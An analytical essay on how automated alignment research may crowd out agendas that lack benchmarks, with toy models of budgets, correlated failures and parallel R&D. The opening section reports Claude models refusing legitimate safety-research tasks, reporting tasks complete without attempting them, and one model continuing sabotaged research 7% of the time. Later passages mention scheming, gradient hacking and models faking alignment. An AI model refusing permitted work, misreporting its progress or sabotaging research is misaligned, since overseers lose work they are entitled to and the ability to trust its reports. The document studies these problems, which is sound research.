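Souly and colleagues picked purposes for the scenarios that earlier versions of the two Claude models had reacted to unusually, so we can infer little from the rates about an average safety task. But they also ran into two refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text describing the test scenarios. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, until a researcher wrote a page of answers explaining why the research was important. The pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with that page.

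Refusals could be easy to miss in an automated programme. When the models worked alone, they had a tool for reporting that a task was complete, and both refusing models often used it without attempting the task. Some started work after two or three automatic reminders. A laboratory that recorded only completed tasks would see an agenda that used its hours and produced nothing.

The problem had largely disappeared by April 2026. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview across a larger set of 297 scenarios. The models worked alone in every scenario. When asked, all the tested models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so they may behave differently in a real laboratory.

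A model could also avoid work less openly, by doing it badly. UK AISI again found no model that began to sabotage research unprompted. In a separate test, the models had to continue research that an earlier model had already started to sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

Refusal therefore currently looks like a minor cause of drift. But refusals went from rare to frequent to almost absent over a few releases from one developer. A laboratory that runs one model could lose access to an agenda with its next upgrade, whereas in a human research group, others can take on a project if a few members object to it.

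### A budget that follows measured gains

The pressures described so far might leave an agenda with a bit less than its share, but the way a laboratory sets its budgets can make the shortfall much larger.

Suppose a laboratory divides its agent time equally among post-training, interpretability and agent foundations. After each round it multiplies each agenda's allocation by a growth factor based on measured gains, then scales the allocations to fit the total. Post-training has many benchmarks and earns a factor of 1.5. Interpretability has some and earns 1.2. Agent foundations has no measure on which to show a gain, so its factor is 1.0. After t rounds, the share of agenda i is

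shareᵢ = gᵢᵗ / (1.5ᵗ + 1.2ᵗ + 1.0ᵗ)

where gᵢ is that agenda's growth factor.

| Round | Post-training | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 22.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 88.9% | 9.5% | 1.5% |

After ten rounds, the entropy of the split has fallen from 1.58 bits to 0.57, which is equivalent to going from three equally funded agendas to about one and a half. But the laboratory has learned nothing about which agenda is right. The table would be identical if agent foundations researchers had solved a central problem in round three, because no benchmark would have detected it.

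Most of the damage comes from compounding. If the laboratory ignored the previous split and divided each round's budget in proportion to the latest factors, the shares would stay at 40.5%, 32.4% and 27.0%. Compounding also makes mistakes slow to correct. Suppose that after round ten somebody invents a good measure for agent foundations, so that agent foundations' factor rises to 1.5, while post-training's falls to 1.0. Agent foundations would need another ten rounds to catch up with post-training.

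The example exaggerates by assuming that growth factors stay constant. Most of the improvement in the August experiments came early in each run, so an agenda judged on a fixed set of benchmarks would soon run out of gains to report. New benchmarks could restore its growth, but they are easiest to build for agendas that already have some. There is no public evidence that any laboratory uses a rule like this, but a manager who gives a little more each quarter to whichever team showed the best graph would be using something close to it.

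### Narrower topics in the natural sciences

Some large-scale evidence on AI and the choice of topics comes from outside alignment. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI. On a sample labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

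To compare the range of subjects the papers covered, they used another model to map each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of non-AI papers and measured the diameter of each batch. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in over 70% of more than two hundred sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

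Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't. They therefore had good reason to keep using it, whatever its effect on the range of topics studied.

The apparent cause of this narrowing resembles the problem facing agendas that have no score. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much scientists used AI on it, while the amount of available data appeared to matter a lot. They suspect that questions about the origins of natural phenomena get less attention because data on them are necessarily scarce. The narrowing seems to come from many scientists starting in the same places, rather than from AI papers leading to less varied research. The papers that cited a given AI paper covered slightly more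 ground (3.46%) than those that cited a non-AI paper.

This is closer to agenda variety than anything in the automated alignment experiments, since it concerns what people study and not only how. But the setting is very different from automated alignment research. People chose all of these topics, they mostly used older kinds of machine learning rather than language models, and the study left out computer science and mathematics. Hao and colleagues also concede that they can't fully establish causation. And 4.63% is a small difference between two groups of papers, one of which is less than 1% of the total, so natural science as a whole need not have become narrower. The study makes it more plausible that effort follows data, but it doesn't support anything as drastic as the budget table.

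### The case for doing the checkable work first

Starting with scorable work might even be a good plan. Carlsmith argues that the order of automation matters, and distinguishes three kinds of work: tasks that aim to raise a number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research, where people check results mainly by thinking about them. He is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Once that works, huge numbers of automated researchers could find better ways to check the rest. They could test scalable oversight, study how training generalises, make models more transparent and develop methods for detecting scheming. Laboratories could then use the results to automate conceptual research safely.

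Part of the argument is that if AI systems speed up AI development while safety research still depends on a small number of people, those people may run out of time. On this view, a laboratory that holds agents back from checkable work to keep the agendas balanced delays the tools that the conceptual agendas need.

Anthropic makes a similar claim about the April experiment. It thinks automated research is already practical on problems with gradable outcomes, and argues that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would extend it to problems that nobody can grade. A weak teacher, like a person reviewing fuzzy research, has to supervise work it can't reliably judge.

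This is a reasonable argument, but it only justifies some of the drift. Carlsmith's plan needs effort to move to conceptual work at some point, and a budget that follows measured gains doesn't provide for that shift. The plan also favours scorable research that improves evaluation. Weak-to-strong supervision and better lie detectors do this, but improving a small model's sycophancy score mostly doesn't. A laboratory could cite Carlsmith while running hundreds of agents on benchmarks that don't help the conceptual work he wants to make possible.

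Bowkis and colleagues doubt that checkable work will unlock as much as this. Tasks that look crisp contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and what the transcript shows, and those decisions affect what anyone can conclude from the result. The tools for checking fuzzy work also depend on fuzzy judgements. If a laboratory trains a model to predict the results of honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design good ones, the training can only be as good as the existing tests. Oversight protocols such as debate break a hard judgement into easier ones, but experts still disagree about some of those, and combining them is difficult when the evidence is correlated.

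They also consider human judgement systematically flawed at steering a body of research, which means deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Their example of a failure is the aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves despite a lack of evidence. Experiments eventually forced physicists to give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct such a mistake, because it might come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

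This is a problem for Carlsmith's plan because someone has to decide when the evaluation tools are good enough to move effort to conceptual research. If people are bad at steering research, they may also be bad at judging when to make that move. But it is equally a problem for anyone who thinks they know a better split. Bowkis and colleagues give no reason to believe that an even division would be closer to right.

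The two sides agree on quite a lot. Carlsmith also expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, and he regards shortages of data, time and money as extremely serious. They disagree mainly about how far success on checkable tasks will carry over to work that is harder to check, and neither side has experimental results on this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing it with tasks that specialists can judge easily and non-specialists cannot. If non-specialists using AI-built oversight tools reached the same verdicts as the specialists, Carlsmith's order of work would look considerably safer.

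### Agent foundations as a test case

Agent foundations has a small literature and no benchmarks, and models have been bad at it for years. In 2024, a researcher in the field compared chatbots' help with code and with theory. The code was often wrong at first, but it usually worked after enough corrections. On theory, Claude and GPT-4 agreed with whatever the researcher wrote and summarised it back, and their own reasoning was usually wrong.

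AI has since become much better at mathematics, which ought to help an agenda that produces definitions and theorems. METR counts three problems from well-known lists that people solved with AI in 2026, one of which is half of a two-part problem. The most famous is the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when one polynomial map can undo another. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. METR considers three solutions weak evidence of a general acceleration, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades.

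However, mathematicians had stated the Jacobian conjecture precisely long before any model worked on it, and checking a counterexample is mostly calculation. METR points out that a discovery made with a generic prompt can still rely on expertise, because someone has to choose the problem and verify the solution. In agent foundations, stating the problem is most of the work. Altair's *Agent foundations*, one of the ten outputs from 2025, draws the general contrast that a theorem derived from axioms can be valid without describing anything real, whereas a scientific theory has to match what people observe.

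For example, suppose an automated researcher defines a "correctable" AI system as one that expects the same reward whether or not someone presses its off switch. It follows almost immediately that the system gains nothing by disabling the switch. A proof checker could quickly confirm this, and it sounds like progress on shutdown. But the system also loses nothing if the switch breaks, so it has no reason to keep the switch working or to tell anyone about the fault. The proof also doesn't show whether a trained neural network would ever fit the definition. Both objections are about the choice of definition, and proof checking would not have raised them because it doesn't test whether a definition captures what an off switch is for.

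Some mathematicians see a version of this problem in their own field. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs, which machines can now produce, were always a by-product. Many mathematicians would probably be happy to have the theorems too. Collas's argument applies more strongly to agent foundations, because its theorems are only useful if they help people design or judge actual AI systems.

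Reports from researchers who use AI for this work fit the distinction. In the discussion from March 2026, a member of one small team wrote that models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", a way to find known facts. The models could sometimes combine a few such facts to complete a technically dense proof, but they were almost always useless for anything novel. According to later replies, Claude had begun to speed up the team's coding dramatically and could run simple experiments well. One reply said it was still unclear whether Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were any better at new theory. These are a handful of comments from a few people, who had only just gained access to the newest models.

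So models can now do some of the work in agent foundations, mainly the parts whose answers someone can check. If a laboratory counted verified theorems as the agenda's measured gain, the agenda's growth factor in the budget example would rise above 1.0, and the agenda would lose ground more slowly. But the count would reward agents for choosing definitions that make theorems easy to prove. The few people who can tell whether a definition fits the problem would then have far more to read.

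## When spreading effort beats backing the favourite

An agenda can lose effort for bad reasons and still be a poor bet, so a laboratory that notices crowding out doesn't yet know whether to reverse it. A small model helps show when a second agenda is worth funding. The inputs to the models below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for real alignment agendas.

### Two agendas and a fixed budget

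Suppose that agenda i succeeds with probability

pᵢ = qᵢ(1 − e^(−xᵢ/k))

where qᵢ is the chance that the agenda is sound, meaning that its account of the problem is right and its methods can work, and xᵢ is the effort it receives. The constant k sets how slowly returns diminish. A sound agenda has a 63% chance of succeeding after k units of effort and 86% after 2k. The overall chance never rises above q, because effort can't rescue an unsound agenda.

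A laboratory has 100 units to divide between a favourite with q = 0.4 and an outsider with q = 0.1, and it wants at least one of them to succeed. Assume for now that whether one is sound is independent of whether the other is. With k = 25, putting all 100 units into the favourite gives a 0.4 × (1 − e^(−4)) = 39.3% chance of success. If the laboratory moves 30 units to the outsider, the favourite's chance falls only to 37.6%, while the outsider gets a 7.0% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − (1 − 0.376)(1 − 0.070) = 41.9%.

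With k = 200, the same move is a mistake. The favourite is still far from its ceiling after 70 units, so the last 30 would have done more good there.

| Favourite / outsider | k = 25 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 39.3% | 15.7% |
| 70 / 30 | 41.9% | 13.0% |
| 50 / 50 | 40.2% | 10.9% |
| 0 / 100 | 9.8% | 3.9% |

Minimising the chance that both agendas fail gives a simple rule for the best split:

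favourite's effort − outsider's effort = k × ln(favourite's odds / outsider's odds)

The odds of soundness are 0.4/0.6 for the favourite and 0.1/0.9 for the outsider, a ratio of 6, and ln 6 is about 1.79. With k = 25 the gap should be 45 units, so the best split is about 72/28. With k = 200 the gap would have to be 358 units, which is more than the whole budget, so the favourite gets everything. In this example, splitting the budget is better whenever k is below about 56.

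The rule makes sense because failure is evidence against an agenda. If the favourite has produced nothing after 45 units, its odds of being sound have fallen from 2:3 to 1:9, which is where the outsider started. The laboratory then has no reason to prefer either agenda and should split the remaining effort evenly.

The gain from spreading is under three percentage points here, and even unlimited effort on both agendas would reach only 46%, against 40% for the favourite alone. Spreading matters much more if the laboratory has ranked the agendas wrongly. If the outsider actually has q = 0.4, backing only the supposed favourite gives 9.8%, while the 70/30 split gives 34.7%. A laboratory that distrusts its ranking, however, should already have moved its two estimates closer together. With estimates of 0.3 and 0.2, the best split at k = 25 is 57/43. Bowkis and colleagues consider human judgement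 systematically flawed at steering research, so estimates as far apart as 0.4 and 0.1 may be overconfident.

### Which resource runs out first

The rule depends on the size of the budget relative to k, so the case for spreading effort is stronger when agents are cheap and plentiful. If the budget doubles to 200 units at k = 25, the favourite still gets 45 units more than the outsider, but the outsider's share of the budget rises from 28% to 39%.

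But more agent hours add to effort only if the other resources keep up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI systems that speed up AI research. They warn that human labour, computing for experiments and computing for running the agents could each become a bottleneck if the inputs are complements, meaning more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If a laboratory adds computing for agents much faster than it adds people, each further agent contributes less.

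It isn't clear how severe the computing bottleneck would be. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing at leading AI companies, and its two models give opposite results. Labour and computing are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but strong complements in a model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In the second model, the elasticity of substitution is near zero, so extra labour is almost useless without extra computing. Both estimates use limited data, which come from research on AI capabilities rather than alignment.

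In the extreme case, every unit of research needs fixed amounts of agent time and review. A laboratory with enough agents for 1,000 units but enough reviewers for only 40 can then do 40 units of useful research. At k = 25, the favourite should get the first 45 units, so the laboratory should give it all 40, even though most of its agents would be idle.

Which agendas a laboratory can pursue together also depends on which resource is scarce. Agent foundations needs so little computing that a laboratory whose processors are full can run agents on it while taking almost nothing from a favourite such as post-training. If reviewer time is scarce, adding agent foundations takes more of it from the favourite than adding almost any other agenda would.

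### Parallel research before AI

Economists studied a similar problem in weapons development during the Cold War. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memorandum for RAND, concluded that the US Air Force might do best to run competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of a programme. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, the best approach was quite uncertain, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

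*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the example from Nelson's better-known 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each test has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. A bad design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops a good design if it finds one and a bad one if it doesn't.

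With n prototypes, the chance that none is good is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions is therefore 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ.

| Prototypes at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
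| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype pays for itself even if time is worth nothing, and the third is worth building if a month costs $1 million.

Scherer's main objection is that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three in turn and stops at the first good one, the expected cost drops to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. If each month costs $1 million, the total is $146.1 million, so building in parallel is still cheaper. Building in turn is cheaper only if a month costs less than about $500,000. For alignment, the choice similarly depends on how much time a laboratory has before it needs the results. If it expects to train a dangerous system within two years, it can't wait for one agenda to fail before starting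 the next.

The atomic bomb project is an extreme case of funding several approaches before knowing which would work. According to Scherer, the US government initially supported five ways of producing the bomb's fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and their ranking by perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, experts considered centrifuges one of the best options. By November 1942, the government had cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable. A project that backed only its favourite at the end of 1941 could have lost most of a year. But few programmes have that much money or urgency, and everyone involved in this one could tell whether a method was producing the material.

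Starting with many approaches and then narrowing down requires an early test that separates the good ones from the bad. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, looked at the choices and outcomes in 21 real projects and found that a fairly slow rate of learning explained them best. So even in engineering, it may take a while to learn which approach is best. In alignment, researchers also disagree about what a good early result would be.

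On tasks that can be scored, automated researchers can already start by exploring many plans and then concentrate on the best ones. *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a tree of competing research plans and chooses which to pursue next partly by how much of its budget remains. It weights each branch by its average score so far, raised to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget left (the power is capped at 10). If two branches average 0.6 and 0.4, the better one gets 60% of the weight at the start, 69% at the halfway point and 98% when a tenth of the budget is left. Exploring early makes sense because there is still time to use what is learned.

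Across 12 AI research tasks, the system scored 10.3% higher on average than AutoResearch, with 50.6% fewer attempts. AutoResearch always builds on its current best attempt. Each task had its own fixed score, so this is evidence about varying the methods used on a task. The budget counted only the text that the models read and wrote, not processor time. A laboratory has several separate budgets, a problem that Yu and colleagues leave to future work.

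Scherer also simulated how the cost of each attempt affects the best number of attempts. He imagined throwing darts blindly at a board with 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few very large, worth about $7,000 on average. When each throw cost $4,000 or less, throwing at least 100 darts was worthwhile, even though about 36 of the first 100 landed on a payoff already won. When throws cost nearly as much as they returned, the best number was between 15 and 40. He adds that an organisation that favours certain technical approaches would hit the same payoffs more often and so gain less from each throw. Copies of one model that converge on a few methods have the same problem.

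### Agendas that fail together

In the two-agenda model so far, whether one agenda is sound has been independent of whether the other is. Suppose instead that the outsider relies on the favourite's central assumption plus one of its own, so it can be sound only if the favourite is. With the same inputs and k = 25, the 70/30 split gives 38.0%, worse than the 39.3% from putting all effort into the favourite.

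No other split would beat concentration either. When both agendas are sound, a unit of effort does equally well on either, and when only the favourite is sound, any effort spent on the outsider is wasted. The only reason to fund the outsider was that it might be sound when the favourite isn't, and that case no longer arises.

But if at most one of the two agendas can be sound, the 70/30 split gives 44.6%, better than when they were independent. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that sometimes only one approach is right in basic research, and nobody knows in advance which. The control agenda makes pessimistic assumptions, so it is probably a better hedge against post-training failing than another agenda that shares post-training's optimistic assumptions.

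The names of agendas are a poor guide to how correlated they are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early to fake good behaviour. In its table, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a post-training method, has the same six weaknesses as weak-to-strong supervision, which belongs to scalable oversight. A laboratory that moved half its agents from one to the other would be working on more agendas but would be no better protected against those six conditions.

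Debate and representation engineering, which finds and edits concepts inside a model, do much better as a pair. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a model that fakes good behaviour, while representation engineering might not. Representation engineering should be less vulnerable than debate to colluding AI systems and to tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it. The only weakness they clearly assign to both in their table is that a model might generalise dangerously from its alignment training.

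These entries are theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and other researchers would probably fill in some of them differently. But comparing how techniques fail is more useful than asking which one is best. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the others.

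One reason to spread effort is that developers can stack techniques as layers of protection. If each of ten techniques fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be safer than the stack.

Stacking also helps when a laboratory can't tell which agenda succeeded. The two-agenda model leaves out this problem, but "at least one success" is only useful if the laboratory can identify it. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that society can identify the best of several parallel results when they say it benefits only from that one. An alignment team with three rival methods and no trustworthy test might deploy the wrong one. It could use all three at once if they are compatible, but Dung and Mai note that they may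 not be. Debate, for instance, assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas developers now train most abilities first.

Dasgupta and Maskin also explain why researchers left to themselves tend to choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two rival teams each have a 30% chance of solving a problem. If they use the same approach, they succeed or fail together, and society gets a solution 30% of the time. If their approaches are independent, the chance of a solution rises to 51%. Suppose also that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and that each is equally likely to finish first when both succeed. Each team's chance of the prize then rises from 15% to 25.5% when one of them moves to an independent approach. The team that moves bears the whole burden of working on something unusual, but half of the 21-point gain goes to its rival.

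A laboratory that owns all the agents can count the whole gain, so in principle it can avoid this mistake. But if it rewards each agent for its own place on a leaderboard, the agents are in much the same position as the rival teams.

### Ten papers with one assumption

An agenda can be useful without producing a finished technique if it produces evidence about whether a particular AI system is safe. The laboratory has to combine that evidence before deciding whether to deploy the system, and correlation matters here too.

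Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by automated researchers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but they might all assume that the persona selection model, a theory of how AI agents behave, is correct. If that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher than the papers suggest. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the ones below are illustrative.

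Suppose the laboratory starts with even odds that the system is safe. Each paper reports a test that a safe system always passes. If the paper's assumption is right, an unsafe system passes half the time, so each pass doubles the odds of safety. If the assumption is wrong, every system passes, so the paper is uninformative. The assumption has an 80% chance of being right, whether or not the system is safe.

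An unsafe system passes all ten tests with probability 0.8/1,024 + 0.2, or about 0.201, so the correct odds that the system is safe are 1/0.201, or about 5 to 1. That leaves a one in six chance that it is unsafe. Simply multiplying ten doublings would wrongly give odds of 1,024 to 1, or about a one in a thousand chance that it is unsafe.

More papers of the same kind hardly help. The first five give odds of 4.4 to 1, and even a million would not get past 5 to 1, because there is a 20% chance that none of them is informative. If the last five papers instead use a different assumption, with an independent 80% chance of being right, the odds become 1/(0.8/32 + 0.2)², or about 20 to 1. Ten papers with ten independent assumptions would give 165 to 1.

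An agenda that is unlikely to produce a finished technique may still be worth funding for evidence that doesn't depend on the favourite agenda's assumptions. This may be the best argument for funding a variety of agendas in automated research, because agents can produce papers very quickly.

Spreading effort across agendas helps less when one model writes all the papers. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of correlated error: the agents' shared weights and training, biases that human reviewers have in common, and shared assumptions or methods in the research itself. Separate agendas mainly address the third. Suppose there is a further 10% chance that a blind spot in the model makes all its papers uninformative, whatever their agenda. The odds from two assumptions then fall from 20 to 1 to about 7 to 1, and adding more agendas could not raise them above 10 to 1. Exceeding that limit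 would require some evidence from people or a different model.

A laboratory also has to reassess these correlations as new models appear. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new model that learns to manipulate its own training, which is called gradient hacking. If papers from several agendas had each assumed that models couldn't do this, they would all become unreliable at once.

### Agendas that need each other, and agendas that need a minimum

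Some agendas are useless without others. UK AISI's alignment team described theory, experiments and engineering as dependent on one another, and a debate protocol with a proof wouldn't protect anyone without a working training method. If success requires two agendas to both work, the probability of success is p₁ × p₂ rather than the chance that at least one works.

This changes the best split. Putting all the effort into one agenda now gives zero. With the original inputs and k = 25, a 70/30 split gives 2.6% and an even split 3.0%. The even split is also best at k = 200, where putting everything into the favourite was best before. Which agenda looks more promising doesn't affect the best split, because each q multiplies the result by the same amount for every split. But all this assumes that the agendas depend on each other, and a laboratory that wrongly believes they do will give an even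 share to an agenda it didn't need.

Other agendas need a minimum effort before they yield anything. A laboratory that takes up agent foundations, for example, has to find someone who can tell a useful definition from an empty one before its AI agents' work on it is worth much. Dasgupta and Maskin's argument for parallel research allows for this. They say such research is generally worthwhile unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification, in which case society should pursue only one project.

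Suppose the outsider's first 30 units achieve nothing, and returns after that follow the same curve as before. At k = 25, a 70/30 split would then give 37.6%, because the outsider would use its whole share to get started. Even the best split gives only 38.5%, compared with 39.3% for the favourite alone. With 100 units to spend, the outsider is worth funding only if its minimum is below about 25. With 200 units, it is clearly worth funding despite the 30-unit minimum, because the best split gives 45.0%, compared with 40.0% for the favourite alone.

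The minimum effort an agenda needs to achieve anything is also a reason not to give every agenda a token share. Twenty agendas with 5 units each would achieve nothing if each needed 10. A laboratory that can't give every agenda the minimum does better to give a few agendas enough, choosing ones that don't all depend on the same assumption.

Some agendas may still be worth keeping going for later use. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a 1969 management study, lists keeping options open among the benefits of parallel work, along with better information and protection against a bad outcome. Dung and Mai suggest holding some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. Their example is a proposed type of AI agent designed not to resist shutdown, which developers could adopt if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem. Developers could switch only if somebody had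 already done the basic research. A laboratory that had dropped the agenda would have to put in the minimum effort again, probably in a hurry.

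## What kept minority approaches alive among human researchers

In most scientific fields nobody decides how many people work on each approach, yet unpopular approaches sometimes last for decades. Philosophers of science have proposed several explanations and turned most of them into simple mathematical models. The researchers in these models have their own ambitions and opinions, and they often don't know what everyone else has found. The explanations apply to copies of one AI model only by analogy, and the analogy fails in places.

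### Credit for a discovery

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, starts in the 1780s, when Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry was challenging the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines an experiment at noon on one day in 1787 that shifts the evidence from 51:49 in favour of phlogiston to 51:49 against it. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, everyone works on phlogiston in the morning and nobody does in the afternoon. Each chemist is reasonable, but the field would be better off if some of them were slower to change their minds.

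Kitcher's main example is a molecule whose structure chemists want to find. They can use X-ray images or build toy models and guess. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them. But in this case only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

A neighbouring country does better because its chemists are selfish. Whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A researcher's chance of the prize is the chance that the method works divided by the number of people using it, so a less promising method can offer a better chance if few people use it.

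Kitcher's basic success curve has the same form as the one in the two-agenda model above, though he assumes that at most one method can work. Suppose 100 researchers choose between a favourite method with at most a 40% chance of working and an outsider with at most a 10% chance. If returns to effort come quickly (k = 5) and everyone works on the favourite, each person has a 0.4% chance of the prize. The first to switch to the outsider would have a 1.8% chance. People gain by switching until 19 of them are on the outsider.

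| | k = 5 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| Everyone chases the prize | 49.8% (81/19 split) | 39.3% (100/0 split) |
| Best possible split | 50.0% (53/47) | 44.6% (67/33) |

With k = 5, researchers acting selfishly bring the community almost to the best result. With k = 25, their selfishness doesn't help at all, because a lone researcher can do so little on the outsider that leaving the favourite slightly lowers their chance of winning the prize.

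Kitcher finds a worse trap when a method needs several people to make progress. In his example, a method's chance of success rises slowly at first as people join, then faster, and either method reaches its full potential with 15 people. A researcher who switches methods alone then has a 0.13% chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.40% for staying. If four switch together, each has a 0.44% chance. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director, who can switch a whole group at once.

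The operator of an automated research programme can reassign forty copies of a model as easily as one. But the copies lack human researchers' ambition, since they have no careers and no use for prizes. A laboratory could imitate the incentive of a prize by dividing the credit for each method among the copies using it and instructing each copy to maximise its own credit, though copies might respond to this differently from people.

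In Kitcher's model, researchers switch approaches one at a time and see how the number working on each changes. A hundred copies of an AI agent with the same information might all notice that the minority approach is uncrowded and switch to it in the same round, leaving none on the popular one. Random variation in the agents' output would prevent some of this, and a laboratory could prevent more by having them choose in turn.

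Errors of judgement are harder to fix. Kitcher assumes that everyone knows each method's chances, which he defends as idealising scientists' rough sense that an approach has too many people or too few. People's rough judgements differ, so a few will probably overrate the outsider and join it. Copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake. If they all put the outsider's chance at 1% instead of 10%, the apparent chance of the prize for the first copy to switch at k = 5 drops from 1.8% to 0.18%, so none of them switch.

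Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when a method produces one, and he makes a similar assumption about rival theories. In the phlogiston example, a field that backs only the theory with a 51% chance of being true gains little on average (0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, if being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth −1). Dividing researchers between the theories is worth more if it is likely to settle the dispute. If a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its known problems, and settling the dispute is worth 0.5, the division is worth 0.25. But this relies on the assumption, which Kitcher calls "very optimistic", that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true.

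Alignment researchers can't rely on that. An agenda might deal with every known objection and still fail on the first system that could deceive its developers. If a laboratory awarded the prize to the agenda with the best results so far, it would reward agendas for having something to measure, which is the drift it was trying to prevent.

### Being first

Scientists usually give credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this priority rule as a way to divide resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little, such as finding the structure of a molecule.

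To see how the rule affects people's choices, suppose two programmes pursue the same discovery independently, with a 40% and a 10% chance of success. Both succeed 4% of the time. If society awarded a full prize for every success, it would award half a prize on average for a 46% chance of the discovery. If it awards a prize only to the first, and each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the programme with the 40% chance can expect 0.38 of a prize and the other 0.08. The total is now 0.46 of a prize, which matches the 46% chance of the discovery.

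The priority rule has cut the outsider's expected reward by a fifth and the favourite's by only a twentieth. Compared with rewarding every success, it therefore pushes people slightly towards the favourite, though it still leaves some reason to join the outsider.

It would also be a poor rule for alignment, where a second reassuring result can be worth a lot if it relies on a different assumption from the first, as in the earlier example of ten safety papers. A laboratory that paid only for the first result would discourage this kind of evidence. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that in science generally the rule discourages researchers from repeating each other's experiments, and that Strevens's defence of it depends on strong assumptions about how many findings would hold up if the experiments were repeated.

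A leaderboard that ranks agents by their best score has much the same effect, because an agent gets nothing for confirming another's result. But this is easier to correct among agents than among people. A young scientist who spends three years repeating other people's work may not get a job afterwards, whereas an operator can assign a copy of a model to do it without harming anyone's career. If the same model produced the original result, though, the repeat may contain the same mistake.

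### Slow news

Limited communication can divide a field, as credit can. In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), researchers always work on whatever they believe is best, and the field stays divided because they don't all see the same results.

He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. The old treatment is well understood, so using it reveals nothing about the new one. The researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two whose estimates are above 0.5 test the new treatment, and the other two stick with the old one.

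Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result is one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse, so each multiplies the odds that it is better by 2/3. If everyone sees both results, the four beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so nobody tests the treatment again and no new evidence can correct the mistake. In this example, that happens 16% of the time.

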